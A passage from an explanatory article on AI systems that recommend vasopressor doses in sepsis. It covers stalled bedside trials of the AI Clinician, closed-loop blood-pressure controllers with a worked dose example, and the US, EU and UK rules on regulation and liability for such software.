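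MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the first study's silent tests as already done. The next study was to put the system on bedside computers in four intensive care units, for 64 patients with early sepsis. Doctors would say whether each suggested dose seemed too high, too low or appropriate, whether it changed their prescription, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it. The team would also record system failures and missing data. The study had no comparison group and was meant to prepare for a large randomised trial.

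It was due to finish in June 2023. As of June 2026, the registry entry *AI Clinician XP2* had not been updated since February 2023, and its status was "unknown", the label for studies whose sponsors have stopped updating them. Neither study appears to have published results, and no randomised trial of the AI Clinician seems to have started.

HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reported that the OVISS team planned to introduce the model in real clinical settings, but no bedside study of the rule seems to have followed by late 2026. The Cleveland Clinic designed its vasopressin pilot to test the kind of prompt such a study would need, though with fixed dose ranges instead of a learned rule.

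This slow progress is typical. A comment published by the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM, 2025) calls the bedside use of such algorithms "exceedingly limited" and attributes this largely to the cost and complexity of processing patient data in real time. Doctors may be more willing to use them than this suggests. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians saw little use for AI in routine first steps but were more open to its advice on choosing a vasopressor, often provided they trusted the data, though only five people answered that part of the study.

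### Devices that only hold a pressure target

In most intensive care units, doctors set a target for blood pressure and nurses adjust the infusion to reach it. A closed-loop controller automates the nurse's part. It reads the MAP, compares it with the doctor's target and changes the pump rate, in the simplest case by:

change in dose = K × (target − MAP)

K sets how strongly the device reacts. If K is 0.005 µg/kg/min for each mm Hg, the target is 65 mm Hg and the woman's MAP is 57, the device would raise her norepinephrine by 0.04 µg/kg/min, to 0.24, and then measure again.

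Such a device needs different evidence than a learned dosing policy does. Researchers can measure within hours how long it kept each patient near the target and how often it overshot, without estimating what would have happened under another treatment. But keeping the woman near 65 mmHg would not show that this was the right target, or that she needed norepinephrine rather than fluid or vasopressin. If her heart were failing, the device would keep raising the dose to reach the target while her blood flow fell, so it needs a maximum dose and an alarm.

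The difference also creates a practical problem for learned policies, which recommend a dose for the next one or four hours. If the program recommends 0.30 and the woman's MAP climbs to 80, the nurse would normally turn the infusion down. A hospital has to decide beforehand whether the dose or the pressure target takes priority. Nurses make many of the adjustments, but the AI Clinician's bedside study involved only doctors, so it left this question for later work.

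### Regulation and responsibility

Most medical AI approved by regulators makes predictions or classifications, such as identifying skin lesions, according to the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*. A program that recommends doses raises harder safety questions, and the rules that apply to it depend on what its makers intend it to do.

In the United States, software that advises clinicians can fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. Among other conditions in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the clinician must be able to review the basis for the advice independently and not rely primarily on the software. A neural network that recommends a new dose every hour for a patient in shock may not meet that condition, in which case the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a device. The FDA has proposed assessing such systems both before and after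 they reach hospitals.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm that a decision based on it could cause. The highest class covers decisions that could cause death or irreversible damage, as a wrong vasopressor dose can. An independent assessor, called a notified body, must approve software in this class before it is sold. The EU's AI Act will add duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight for AI in such devices. In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates software with a medical purpose under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002.

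Approval does not settle who is at fault for a harmful dose. A doctor who prescribes it remains responsible for that decision, but may have had no practical way to check why the program recommended it. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability and safety, uses the AI Clinician as its example. Suppose the woman with pneumonia receives 0.90 µg/kg/min and is injured. If the program recommended that dose from correct data, its maker may be at fault. If the hospital's software had mixed up two units, the hospital or its supplier may be at fault. The doctor may be at fault if they ignored an obvious sign that the dose was wrong, and several of these parties could share the blame.

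The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software as a product, so an injured patient can claim against the maker of a defective program. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. To establish what went wrong, investigators would need the program's version, the readings it received, the dose it recommended, the doctor's response and the dose the pump delivered, with a time recorded for each.
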